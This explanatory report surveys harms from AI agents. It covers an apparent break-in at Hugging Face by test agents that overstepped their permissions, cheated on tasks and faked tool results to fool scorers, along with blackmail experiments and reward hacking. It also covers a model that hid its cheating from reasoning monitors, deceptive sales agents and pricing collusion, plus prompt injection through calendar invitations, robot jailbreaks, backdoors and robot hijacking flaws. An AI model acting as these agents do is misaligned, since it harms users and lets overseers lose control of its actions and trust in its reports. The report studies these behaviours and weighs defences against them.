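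The behaviour was not limited to one set of runs. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) repeated the blackmail scenario with ten models and found an average blackmail rate of 38.73% without safeguards. However, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test. The published scenarios are now widely known, though, and a model that recognises them may behave better than it would in an unfamiliar situation.

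The experiments are therefore poor evidence about whether current models are willing to blackmail people. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence of harmful overreach, because it involved real servers and nobody had designed it to tempt the agents. However, it happened during a test, and an unreleased model carried out most of it.

### Incentives, faulty tests or overreach

Bad incentives are one possible cause of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluation normally measures a model without changing its weights, so passing would not have reinforced the agents' behaviour. If rewards were responsible, they must have influenced the agents earlier, during training, and OpenAI found examples of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour.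 Another agent had to give a social media post a certain time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the computer to change the time and was also rewarded.

OpenAI then reviewed the written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the internal model. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent as training went on, and serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply. This is good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, although it comes from OpenAI's own review. The behaviour doesn't seem to be limited to OpenAI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that agents at Google DeepMind started to cheat when they worked together on maths problems.

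Some agents in the attack risked their own scores, running experiments that could help the others even though they would probably fail their own task as a result. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but other agents persuaded it. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool and believes this habit carried over to the improvised message boards. A reward for useful teamwork may therefore have contributed to the attack, along with the rewards for cheating.

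Another explanation is that the tests were badly set up. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join these discussions. The test's creators consider 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. If their estimate is right, models must have obtained some of the correct answers in unintended ways.

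Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for example, a security alert led staff to agents that were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

Faulty tasks and poor supervision explain why the agents had a reason and an opportunity to cheat, but not why they ignored a limit they understood. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined it. The agent that refused worked in much the same environment as the others, so the environment did not make participation inevitable. This supports the view that the models were prone to overstep their permission. The German wiki case also supports this view, since those agents were answering search questions and still took over somebody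 else's website.

However, the 90% comes from a selected group. The agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and most of them had found it while looking for ways to cheat. Some may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how an average agent would behave.

The three explanations are largely compatible. Training rewarded shortcuts and collaboration, which probably made the models more likely to exceed their permissions, and the impossible tasks gave them an incentive to do so. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Misconfigured tests are the best-supported explanation so far for Anthropic's incidents, but they do not rule out that its models have a similar tendency.

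### Repairing the score

Developers can reduce the reward for cheating by removing impossible tasks. Message-board activity was concentrated on unsolved tasks, which suggests that this would help a lot, but OpenAI has not published a rerun of ExploitGym without the impossible tasks. It also says it cannot easily ensure that every task in a large training run has an intended solution. Agents will meet impossible tasks in ordinary work too, such as when a patient asks for a delivery that no pharmacy can make.

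A score could instead reward an agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. In the earlier example, awarding 8 points for such a report would reduce what the agent gains by cheating from 10 points to 2, and the break-even detection rate from 10% to 2%. But the scorer would have to identify which tasks were impossible. Otherwise an agent could collect the 8 points on every difficult task by reporting that it was impossible.

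### Penalising overreach

OpenAI plans to use additional models to detect and discourage unsafe behaviour during training, but has not yet reported the effect. An earlier OpenAI experiment shows how this approach can fail. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With strong enough training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing about it, which made the cheating harder to detect.

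The agents in the Hugging Face case also tried to hide their cheating. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of faked tool results in at least 96 records, or about 7% of those they examined. All were small tests, mostly aimed at the automated scorer rather than human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results the investigators found in the records OpenAI gave them. Until that is resolved, a monitor that relies only on such records may detect less than it appears to.

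OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning during training and tests. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it reached that conclusion by looking back at a known incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if the team had responded differently than it did in June.

### Stating the limits and offering a way out

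Clear instructions about what an agent may do seem to help, although in July the agents ignored ExploitGym's restrictions on how they could solve the task. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, uses broader standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by more than 99% when the model ran with Codex's instructions and surrounding software.

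That is the largest measured effect of any remedy for this incident, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it. The company changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show how much the new instructions contributed. OpenAI also didn't publish the original rate. Even if only one agent in a thousand still overstepped its limits, a test with 20,000 agents would have 20 that did. In July, a single agent's message was enough to start the main message board.

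An agent may also need an acceptable alternative to cheating. One agent in the Hugging Face attack recognised a serious security breach and wrote that it had no user to notify. In her replication of the blackmail experiment, Gomez gave the models a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. The average blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. Adding an email about the company's compliance rules lowered it further to 0.85%. This is strong evidence, but only for one artificial scenario. Developers could test the same idea on impossible tasks.

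It is difficult to establish whether any of these remedies would have changed the model behind most of the July attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model and could not investigate its training. OpenAI has since shut the model down and locked away its weights.

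## When markets and payments reward harm

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a score that their developer had set. But when an agent sells, buys or pays for things, part of its reward comes from other people, such as customers, competitors and anyone with money to offer. If false claims sell, and a shop keeps retraining its sales agent on whatever sold best, the agent will learn to make more of them, even if the shop never asks it to lie.

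### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this on two small models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

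During training, the model wrote two versions of each text. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

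Once training was done, GPT-4o checked the texts for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | Texts with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
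| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The increase for Llama's sales pitches was much smaller, from about 23 to 27. The summary also pairs results from different training runs. For elections, it puts Llama's gain of 4.9 points next to Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

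El and Zou also measured populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour. Across both models and both training methods, 18 of 20 comparisons showed an increase in some kind of unwanted content. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate, so an audience doesn't always reward falsehood.

Many of the false claims were small. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths instead of 78. A model that learns to add vivid details may sometimes get them wrong, and the experiment does not distinguish such errors from learned deception. A customer allergic to the real material would be harmed in either case.

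The simulated customers could not look anything up or return a product, so the seller faced no penalty for a false claim. El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Like the simulated customers, these people only read the pitches, so the result shows that training made the pitches more persuasive, but not that customers would stay loyal after receiving the product.

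The results also depended on how the researchers described the audience. When they replaced the life stories with details such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore stronger for misrepresentation in sales than for election disinformation. Neither model is close to the best systems of 2026, which may respond differently to such training.

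### High prices without an agreement

Customers can also overpay if agents learn not to compete. For *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error, could not exchange messages, and were not told to collude, but they still settled on prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, and then prices gradually rose again.

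A made-up example shows why this can pay. Two pharmacies buy the same tablets for £6 a pack and share 100 patients a week, who each buy one pack. At a competitive price of £7, each pharmacy sells 50 packs and makes £50 profit. If both charge £10, each makes £200. A pharmacy that cuts its price to £9.90 wins all 100 patients and makes £390, which is £190 more than before. But if its competitor then charges £7 for two weeks and it has to match that price, it makes £150 a week less than it would have at £10. Overall, the price cut leaves it £110 worse off.

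A pricing agent that has tried this often enough can learn to leave the price at £10. The home-care patient then pays £3 more per pack, and an investigator who searches the pharmacies' messages for an agreement will find none.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. Both studies used simulated markets with few sellers. A real market may have new competitors, changing costs and customers who buy less when prices rise, all of which make high prices harder to maintain.

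### Agents that pay the wrong seller

A dishonest seller can also target the customer's agent. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a study led by Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, compared offers and paid.

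The researchers valued a purchase at twice the average price of the items if it met all of the customer's requirements, and at nothing otherwise. If meals cost $10 on average, a customer who paid $10 for the right one got $20 of value and came out $10 ahead, but lost the $10 if the meal lacked something they needed.

The researchers then gave one business a manipulative description. Some versions contained fake awards, invented customer reviews or false warnings about competitors, and others contained hidden instructions to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly resistant, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest hidden instructions. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the dishonest business.

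Fake awards and reviews also brought the dishonest seller more payments from the two smaller models. These are ordinary advertising lies that contain no commands, so a filter that looks for commands would not remove them. To detect a fake award, an agent would have to check with whoever supposedly granted it.

Even the models that resisted manipulation were poor at comparing offers. All the models chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, which did best in one of the tests, took the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. Sellers in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by lowering their prices or improving their service.

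When the agents received 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses, however many they found.

The businesses and customers were invented, and the agents could not learn from earlier purchases. In a real market, refunds and bad reviews would make cheating less profitable. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably out of date. The preference for first offers is harder to dismiss because it appeared in every model tested.

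### Contracts that pay for crimes

In all these markets, the harm was a side effect of a sale, but someone can also offer money for the harm itself. Such a deal is risky for criminals, because the person who pays may get nothing and the person who commits the crime may never receive the money. A go-between could cheat them both or report them to the police.

In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), Juels, Kosba and Shi studied whether a smart contract could replace the go-between. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. It can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out when certain conditions are met, and usually nobody can change it once it is on the blockchain. The paper calls a contract "commission-fair" if it guarantees that the criminal is paid if, and only if, the crime takes place.

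Such a contract must hold the reward in advance, so that the buyer cannot back out, and let both sides use pseudonyms. Blockchains already offered both features. The contract also needs proof of the crime that a program can check, which is far easier for some crimes than for others.

One of the paper's examples is the theft of a secret digital key. A program can check mathematically whether a stolen key is the right one, which took about a hundredth of a second in the researchers' tests. But the first design let the victim cancel the key, making it worthless, and then hand it in to collect the reward. Juels and colleagues had to add rules to prevent this.

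A physical crime leaves nothing that a program can check in this way. The paper's solution is to use a detail that only the criminal could know beforehand. He registers it with the contract in a concealed form and reveals it after the crime. The contract then compares it with a digitally signed news report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives the example of someone who vandalises the Washington Monument and leaves a red balloon there as the detail.

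This is the hardest step because the news report may be wrong or leave out the balloon, and a publisher that learns of the scheme can stop signing its reports. Ordinary contract code also can't interpret a news story. Juels and colleagues formally define fairness for such contracts but don't prove that their design achieves it, because a proof would require a model of the physical world.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* considers contracts that use AI to judge whether a crime took place. A language model could interpret news stories in a way that older contracts could not, so automating this judgment has probably become easier since 2016. But the criminals would depend on a model that strangers, including the police, could fool with a false story or a hidden instruction.

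Contracts that pay for physical crimes are still only a proposal. *Bet and Attack* (2020) extends the idea to groups of attackers who bet on their own success, and proves that they would gain nothing by misstating their bets. The proof covers the payment rules, not whether anyone could carry out the attack. Smart contracts have already been used for fraud, however. *Forsage* (2021) examines a pyramid scheme that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain.

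Juels and colleagues suggest designing blockchains so that a chosen authority, or a group of users, can remove a criminal contract. This would not require everyone to reveal their identity, as a register of users would. The same power could be used to remove lawful contracts, and they leave open who should have it and whether users would accept it.

### When agents have money of their own

An agent with money can pay others to do things it can't do itself. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes several services that make this possible. Coinbase's AgentKit gives agents tools to manage a cryptocurrency wallet, and a payment standard called x402 lets websites charge agents directly. Payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard also have products for agents that shop for customers.

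The paper, updated in 2026, opens with three incidents. An OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker used injected commands to make another agent, AIxbt, send him about $100,000. Alibaba researchers discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

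The Alibaba case is the closest to a harmful incentive, because money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. Marino and Juels worry that agents will come to treat cryptocurrency as a shortcut to many objectives. One case isn't enough to show how common this is, but agents or their owners are certainly interested in cryptocurrency. Weidener and colleagues cite an early study of Moltbook which found that unregulated cryptocurrency activity made up 19.3% of all content.

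Marino and Juels also describe a more serious scenario that has not happened. An owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme. It then uses the proceeds to bet on the deaths of politicians and offers a reward for killing them. No agent paid a person to hurt someone in any of the three real incidents.

The people an agent hires do not have to be criminals. Marino and Juels point out that suppliers may not know that they are dealing with an agent, or that the agent is harmful. An attacker who took over the home-care assistant could have it pay a locksmith to change the patient's lock, or a courier to collect her tablets. Either job would seem to come from an ordinary customer. The attacker would need only an agent that can send messages and make payments, not cryptocurrency.

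Cryptocurrency would make the damage harder to undo. A bank can often reverse a payment or freeze an account, but a blockchain has no central operator that can do so. Marino and Juels acknowledge, however, that the record of payments is public, exchanges may know who their customers are, and the companies behind some currencies can freeze funds. They also acknowledge the objection that these are familiar blockchain crimes carried out by a new kind of user. They reply that agents can act on a much larger scale and make mistakes or pursue goals that their owners never intended.

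### Spending limits and signed authorisations

A spending limit is the simplest safeguard. If software outside the model had blocked any payment above $200, Lobstar Wilde could not have sent $450,000 in a single transfer. Limits work less well against small thefts, such as the $1 to $5 licence fee on the fake software site. A limit of £150 a month on the home-care assistant would still have let the thief collect £84 for the patient's electricity bill.

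The owner could also require a person to approve unusual payments. Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive people into approving a payment without proper checks. If the assistant had shown the patient a request to pay her £84 electricity bill, she would probably have agreed, because the amount and the company name were correct. The request would have protected her only if it had also shown that the account number was new.

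A signed payment authorisation can make that check automatic. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which it developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses digitally signed "mandates" to record what a customer has authorised. If the patient signs a mandate for up to £100 a month to the electricity company's existing account, ordinary code can reject a payment to the thief's account, even if the model requests it.

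The protection depends on how narrow the mandate is. A mandate to pay all household bills would cover the thief's bill too, and one that named every account would need a new signature whenever a company changed its bank. If the assistant could sign mandates itself, an attacker who controlled it could too. A mandate also can't show whether the seller is honest. In the Microsoft experiments, a customer could have authorised exactly $10 for a meal and still paid a restaurant that advertised fake awards.

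### Who owns the agent and who pays for the harm

If investigators could trace each agent to an owner, they could stop the agent and recover the money. Among the unsolved problems of a web full of agents, Deng and colleagues list shared systems for identifying and tracing them. Simple checks may achieve little. Moltbook asked owners to confirm their agents through an account on the social network X, but this did not prevent mass registration. Even a reliable register would mainly identify honest owners, because a criminal can use a stolen identity or an agent registered to someone else.

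Legal liability could give companies a reason to prevent harm. El and Zou argue that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive AI, while the company that uses it pays only if it is found liable. The US Federal Trade Commission Act already prohibits deceptive business practices, so the invented claim about silicone could be unlawful.

A rough calculation shows how high the penalty might have to be. Suppose a shop uses El and Zou's Llama model to compete for 100,000 sales and makes £2 profit on each one it wins. At the measured gain of 5.93 percentage points, training would bring 5,930 more sales and £11,860 more profit, along with about 320 more false pitches. The shop would lose all of that extra profit if each extra false pitch cost it about £37 on average. If only one in 100 of them led to a penalty, the penalty would have to be about £3,700.

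This assumes that the shop can't get the extra sales without the false pitches. If it can, for example by checking each pitch against the product description, a smaller penalty may be enough to make checking worthwhile. El and Zou suggest detecting such behaviour during training, but warn that no set of checks will catch every kind.

Liability is harder to apply to the pharmacies. Competition law usually requires an agreement between companies, and the pharmacies made none. A law could instead hold each pharmacy responsible for the prices its agent sets, but a court would still have to decide whether a price was high because the agents had learned to collude or because costs had risen. Liability also wouldn't deter someone who can't be found or has no money to pay. In the AIxbt case, the thief caused the loss, and holding the agent's owner responsible would have penalised the victim of the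 $100,000 theft.

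## From a hijacked system to physical injury

A thief who steals £84 through the home-care assistant needs only the payment tool to carry out his order. Hurting the patient through her heating takes more steps. The model must write a harmful tool call, the software must pass it on, the thermostat must accept it, the boiler must shut down, and the patient must stay in the cold long enough to fall ill. Something can stop the harm at each step, but some injuries skip several steps.

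### From a tool call to a moving part

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the first part of this chain in *From Thinker to Society*. Software breaks the model's plan into steps, checks whether the agent has permission for each one, and calls the tools that act on the outside world. They warn that steps that seem harmless individually can do damage in combination. A physical device adds two more links. A controller, the small computer inside the device, turns the command into an electrical signal. An actuator, such as a motor or valve, then turns the signal into movement or heat.

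| Link | In the patient's home | What can stop the harm | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model decision | The model writes a call to turn off the heating | The model ignores the injected order | A well-disguised order |
| Tool call | The software sends the call to the heating service | A permission check, or a person who must confirm | A request that looks routine |
| Device controller | The thermostat receives a new temperature | A minimum temperature set by the maker | Any setting above the minimum |
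| Actuator | The boiler shuts down or heats up | A mechanical cut-out that works without software | Anything the boiler does in normal use |
| Person | The bedroom gets cold | The patient or a carer turns the heating back on by hand | A cold night while she is asleep |

The safeguards in the device work even if someone or something misinterprets a text. If the maker has fixed the minimum at 12°C, the thermostat will not accept 5°C, however convincing the email was. A mechanical interlock goes further and physically prevents a dangerous combination of states. In a microwave oven, for example, a switch cuts the power when someone opens the door.

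The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is the classic example of what can happen without mechanical interlocks. Its maker relied on software for protection that these interlocks had provided in an earlier model. Between 1985 and 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. Faulty software and design caused the overdoses, and nobody had hacked the machine.

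The chance of injury is the product of the chances that an order gets past each link, given that it got past the earlier ones. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the model follows 2% of injected orders to turn off the heating, and the software passes on half of the resulting commands. The thermostat's limits let through 20% of those, and in 10% of the remaining cases nobody notices in time. Each attempt then has a 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0002 chance of harming the patient, or 1 in 5,000. Without the thermostat's limits, the chance would be 1 in 1,000. The risk also rises if an attacker can use one link to switch off another.

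### The calendar invitations

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed that an outsider's text can make an AI assistant operate devices in someone's home. They sent a user of Google's Gemini assistant calendar invitations with instructions hidden in the title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title. Later in the same conversation, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on the invitation. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices.

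Google had designed the assistant so that its calendar component could not start the component that controls the home. But the calendar component's output went to a central model that could start both. The attacker needed no special equipment and little more than the victim's email address, although some calendar settings block invitations from unknown senders.

The researchers rated the risks with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored each attack's effect on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, then combined the highest score with the attack's likelihood. The last column shows their estimate of the risk with better safeguards.

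| Effect | Safety impact | Highest impact | Risk at the time | Risk with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | Severe | Critical (privacy) | Critical | Medium |
| Switching on the boiler | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low |
| Turning on the lights | Moderate | Moderate | High | Low |
| Deleting a calendar event | Negligible | Minor (daily life) | Medium | Very low |

The researchers rated the safety impact of opening a window as severe because a burglar could climb in. The threat reached the top rating only because someone could also photograph the user at home. They reserved "critical" safety impact for effects that could kill, such as taking over a moving car. They report that 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high to critical risk, though they list 10 of 14, or 71%. The demonstrations do not establish a success rate for attacks on other users.

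Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring more user confirmations for sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding software to detect injected instructions. It said it had tested these measures internally and rolled them out to all users before the paper appeared. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had sent it videos of them working.

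Nassi and colleagues estimated the lower ratings in the table without testing Gemini again. The estimates are for a combination of five safeguards, which overlaps only partly with Google's list. They assumed that, with these safeguards, an attacker would need expert knowledge, powerful computers and months of preparation. This lowered the likelihood score, an average of six factors rated from 0 to 3, to about 1.17. Anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If one factor had scored a point higher, the attack would have been "moderately likely" and the risk from the open window would have been high instead of medium.

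They also recommend a countdown with a cancel button before an action and a way to reverse the action afterwards. They left the countdown out of their estimate because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. If an attack opens a window, a button that closes it is useful if the user sees the message in time, but not if a burglary has already happened.

### Robots that take orders in words

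A language model that controls a robot can plan movements that are dangerous in themselves. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) tested three early systems of this kind with RoboPAIR, a program that uses one language model to rephrase a harmful request until the robot's model complies. They tried seven harmful tasks five times each on every system. RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on each system, while plain requests succeeded in five, one and three of 35, respectively.

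These identical scores represent very different degrees of danger. The first system, Nvidia's Dolphins, was a driving model that answered questions about short videos. It wrote plans for running into pedestrians, but no car moved. The second was a wheeled robot, the Jackal, whose language model could give it destinations but could not change its sensors or lower-level controls. The third, the Go2 robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree, was the only one for which success meant that a commercially available robot had physically carried out the task.

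The Go2's language model could also switch off the robot dog's obstacle avoidance. Once the researchers got the model to do this, the robot would walk into anything in its path. Obstacle avoidance should have been a separate safeguard, but it offered no protection because the model could disable it.

RoboPAIR is a jailbreak, so the attacker must be able to give the robot orders. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, says such methods take a lot of computing power and require significant access to the model. This is only partly true of the Go2 attack. Robey and colleagues needed at most ten rounds of rephrasing and gave the final orders by voice, but they had first extracted the robot's standing instructions and practised on a similar model. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often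 a current model would comply.

Developers often adapt a general model to a job such as kitchen work by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the original model unchanged. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in these numbers. On seven models, a trigger word in the request produced the complete harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without it, the models gave the expected harmless plan at least 99% of the time. In the laboratory, a request to serve an apple led a robot to pick up a toy knife and use it on a toy hand.

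The success rates are only for writing the plan, which the robot can still fail to carry out. In a simulated household, even the backdoored models' harmless plans achieved their goal in only 45% to 71% of runs on average. A robot running a backdoored model could also hurt someone with no attacker present, because in a version with ten trigger words, other words in the same position set off the harmful plan in up to 2.5% of cases. Limiting the arm's force could soften a blow but would protect less against a blade.

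The same group also built a safeguard in which a second language model checks the robot's plan. For *PROTEA*, Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) inserted harmful steps into 750 ordinary household plans, such as putting metal in a microwave or pouring detergent into a coffee machine. They tested six models as the checker. When the models read a whole plan at once, at least 90% of each model's warnings were correct, but the share of harmful plans they caught ranged from 51% for Microsoft's Phi-4 to 96% for xAI's Grok-3-mini.

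Checking each step separately, while keeping track of where objects were, helped the weaker models. With Grok-3-mini, this method did not catch more harmful plans, and the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 93% to 69%. For example, the model gave a warning when the robot merely approached a bin. In a real home, where harmful plans are rare, even more of the warnings would be false, and people might start to ignore them.

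The hardest harm to detect was the loss of important items, such as keys, wallets and phones. In the group's demonstration, a robot put a medicine container in a box and later threw the box away. Neither movement was dangerous, so a speed limit, force limit or collision sensor would not have stopped either one. To detect the harm, the checking model had to keep track of what was in the box.

### Breaking into the robot itself

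An attacker can also take over a robot without manipulating its language model. *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, published by the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, describes a flaw that the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed on 20 September 2025. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection used to set up a robot's Wi-Fi, and it affected two four-legged models, including the Go2, and two humanoids. Someone within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of a robot. According to the researchers, the infected robot could then find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help.

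Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* quotes Makris as saying that the researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, although an attacker could do more sophisticated things. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a high severity score of 7.3.

On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025). Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* reports that the company also promised better permission management and pointed out that its robots work offline by default. Working offline would not have prevented this attack, because it used Bluetooth, which doesn't need the internet.

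New flaws followed within a year. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over a Unitree G1 humanoid from Bluetooth range and use it to attack another G1. He tested this on two robots in the same room, so it's unclear how far the attack would spread in a warehouse. Unitree fixed the part of the problem in its online service and paid him $5,000. But on 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that a corrected version of the robot's own software was available (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

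The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), and Laflamme warns that an intruder could switch off its collision detection. Training the language model to refuse harmful orders would not prevent this, because the intruder doesn't have to go through the model. Even a robot with perfectly secure Bluetooth may still obey a cleverly worded request. The two kinds of attack can also overlap, since Laflamme says an intruder could replace the robot's AI models or put a backdoor in them.

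### Cars, insulin pumps and a chemical plant

In the best-known attack on a car, two security researchers used ordinary hacking to take control of a moving Jeep Cherokee over the internet in 2015. They got in through its entertainment system. The maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Nassi and colleagues credit the attack with changing how the industry saw the security of connected cars.

An attack on a car's AI model might require only a printed sign. The Brighter Side of News' *Simple printed signs can hijack self-driving cars and robots* describes research at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. Such a model could treat text on a sign or poster as an order and choose an unsafe action. This is indirect prompt injection, with the instructions on a sign instead of in an email. It threatens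 only vehicles and robots that let such a model influence their movements, and separate automatic brakes could still prevent a collision.

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings, so that a patient received too much insulin or none. Medtronic could not adequately fix the pumps with an update, so it recalled them. The agency knew of no confirmed harm to patients. An AI agent connected to such a pump would give an attacker another way to reach it, possibly from a distance.

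Industrial plants often have separate safety controllers that shut down equipment when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. In 2017, attackers put malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the discovery of the malware. The attack involved no AI model, but it shows that attackers can also target a separate safeguard if they can reach it over a network, as they could not with a purely mechanical relief valve.

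The pump and plant cases are evidence about devices, but they do not show how an AI agent controlling those devices would behave under attack. There is still little research on this, and Baek and colleagues list risks to physical systems among their open questions.

### The missing reminder

An attacker could injure the home-care patient without using a device controller or actuator. Suppose she takes a heart tablet every evening, and the attacker sends an email in the pharmacy's name saying that her doctor has stopped it. The assistant accepts this and deletes the reminder, and she doesn't take the tablet. Device limits and interlocks can't prevent this, because the chain runs from the model to the calendar tool and then directly to the patient.

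Nassi and colleagues rated the safety impact of a deleted calendar event as negligible because they were thinking of a missed meeting. That is reasonable for most users, but not for someone who relies on the calendar to remind her to take her medicine. If missing the tablets could kill her, the safety impact on their own scale would be critical. The overall risk would then rise from medium to critical, and the risk with safeguards from very low to medium. Their method can therefore rate the same tool call very differently depending on who lives in the house.

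The assistant could also hide the change by telling the patient that her schedule is up to date, as with the hidden contract deadline in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. The patient might notice a window opening by itself, but she would have no cue that a reminder had failed to ring.

Safeguards other than the device limits are needed. Before removing any medication reminder, the software could require confirmation from the daughter or the pharmacy, reached at a telephone number already on file rather than one from the email. Ordinary code could also compare the reminders with the prescription every day and alert a carer if a reminder was missing. The confirmation would fail if the daughter approved the removal out of habit, and the daily comparison would not work if the assistant could edit the stored prescription.

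A pill dispenser with its own clock and alarm would help too, as long as the assistant could not change its schedule. If the attacker added reminders instead of deleting one, a locked dispenser could prevent an overdose by releasing only one dose at a time. But a dispenser can't make the patient take a dose she believes her doctor has stopped. In that case, she would depend on someone, such as a visiting carer, noticing that the evening tablets are still there.

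### Evidence of actual injuries

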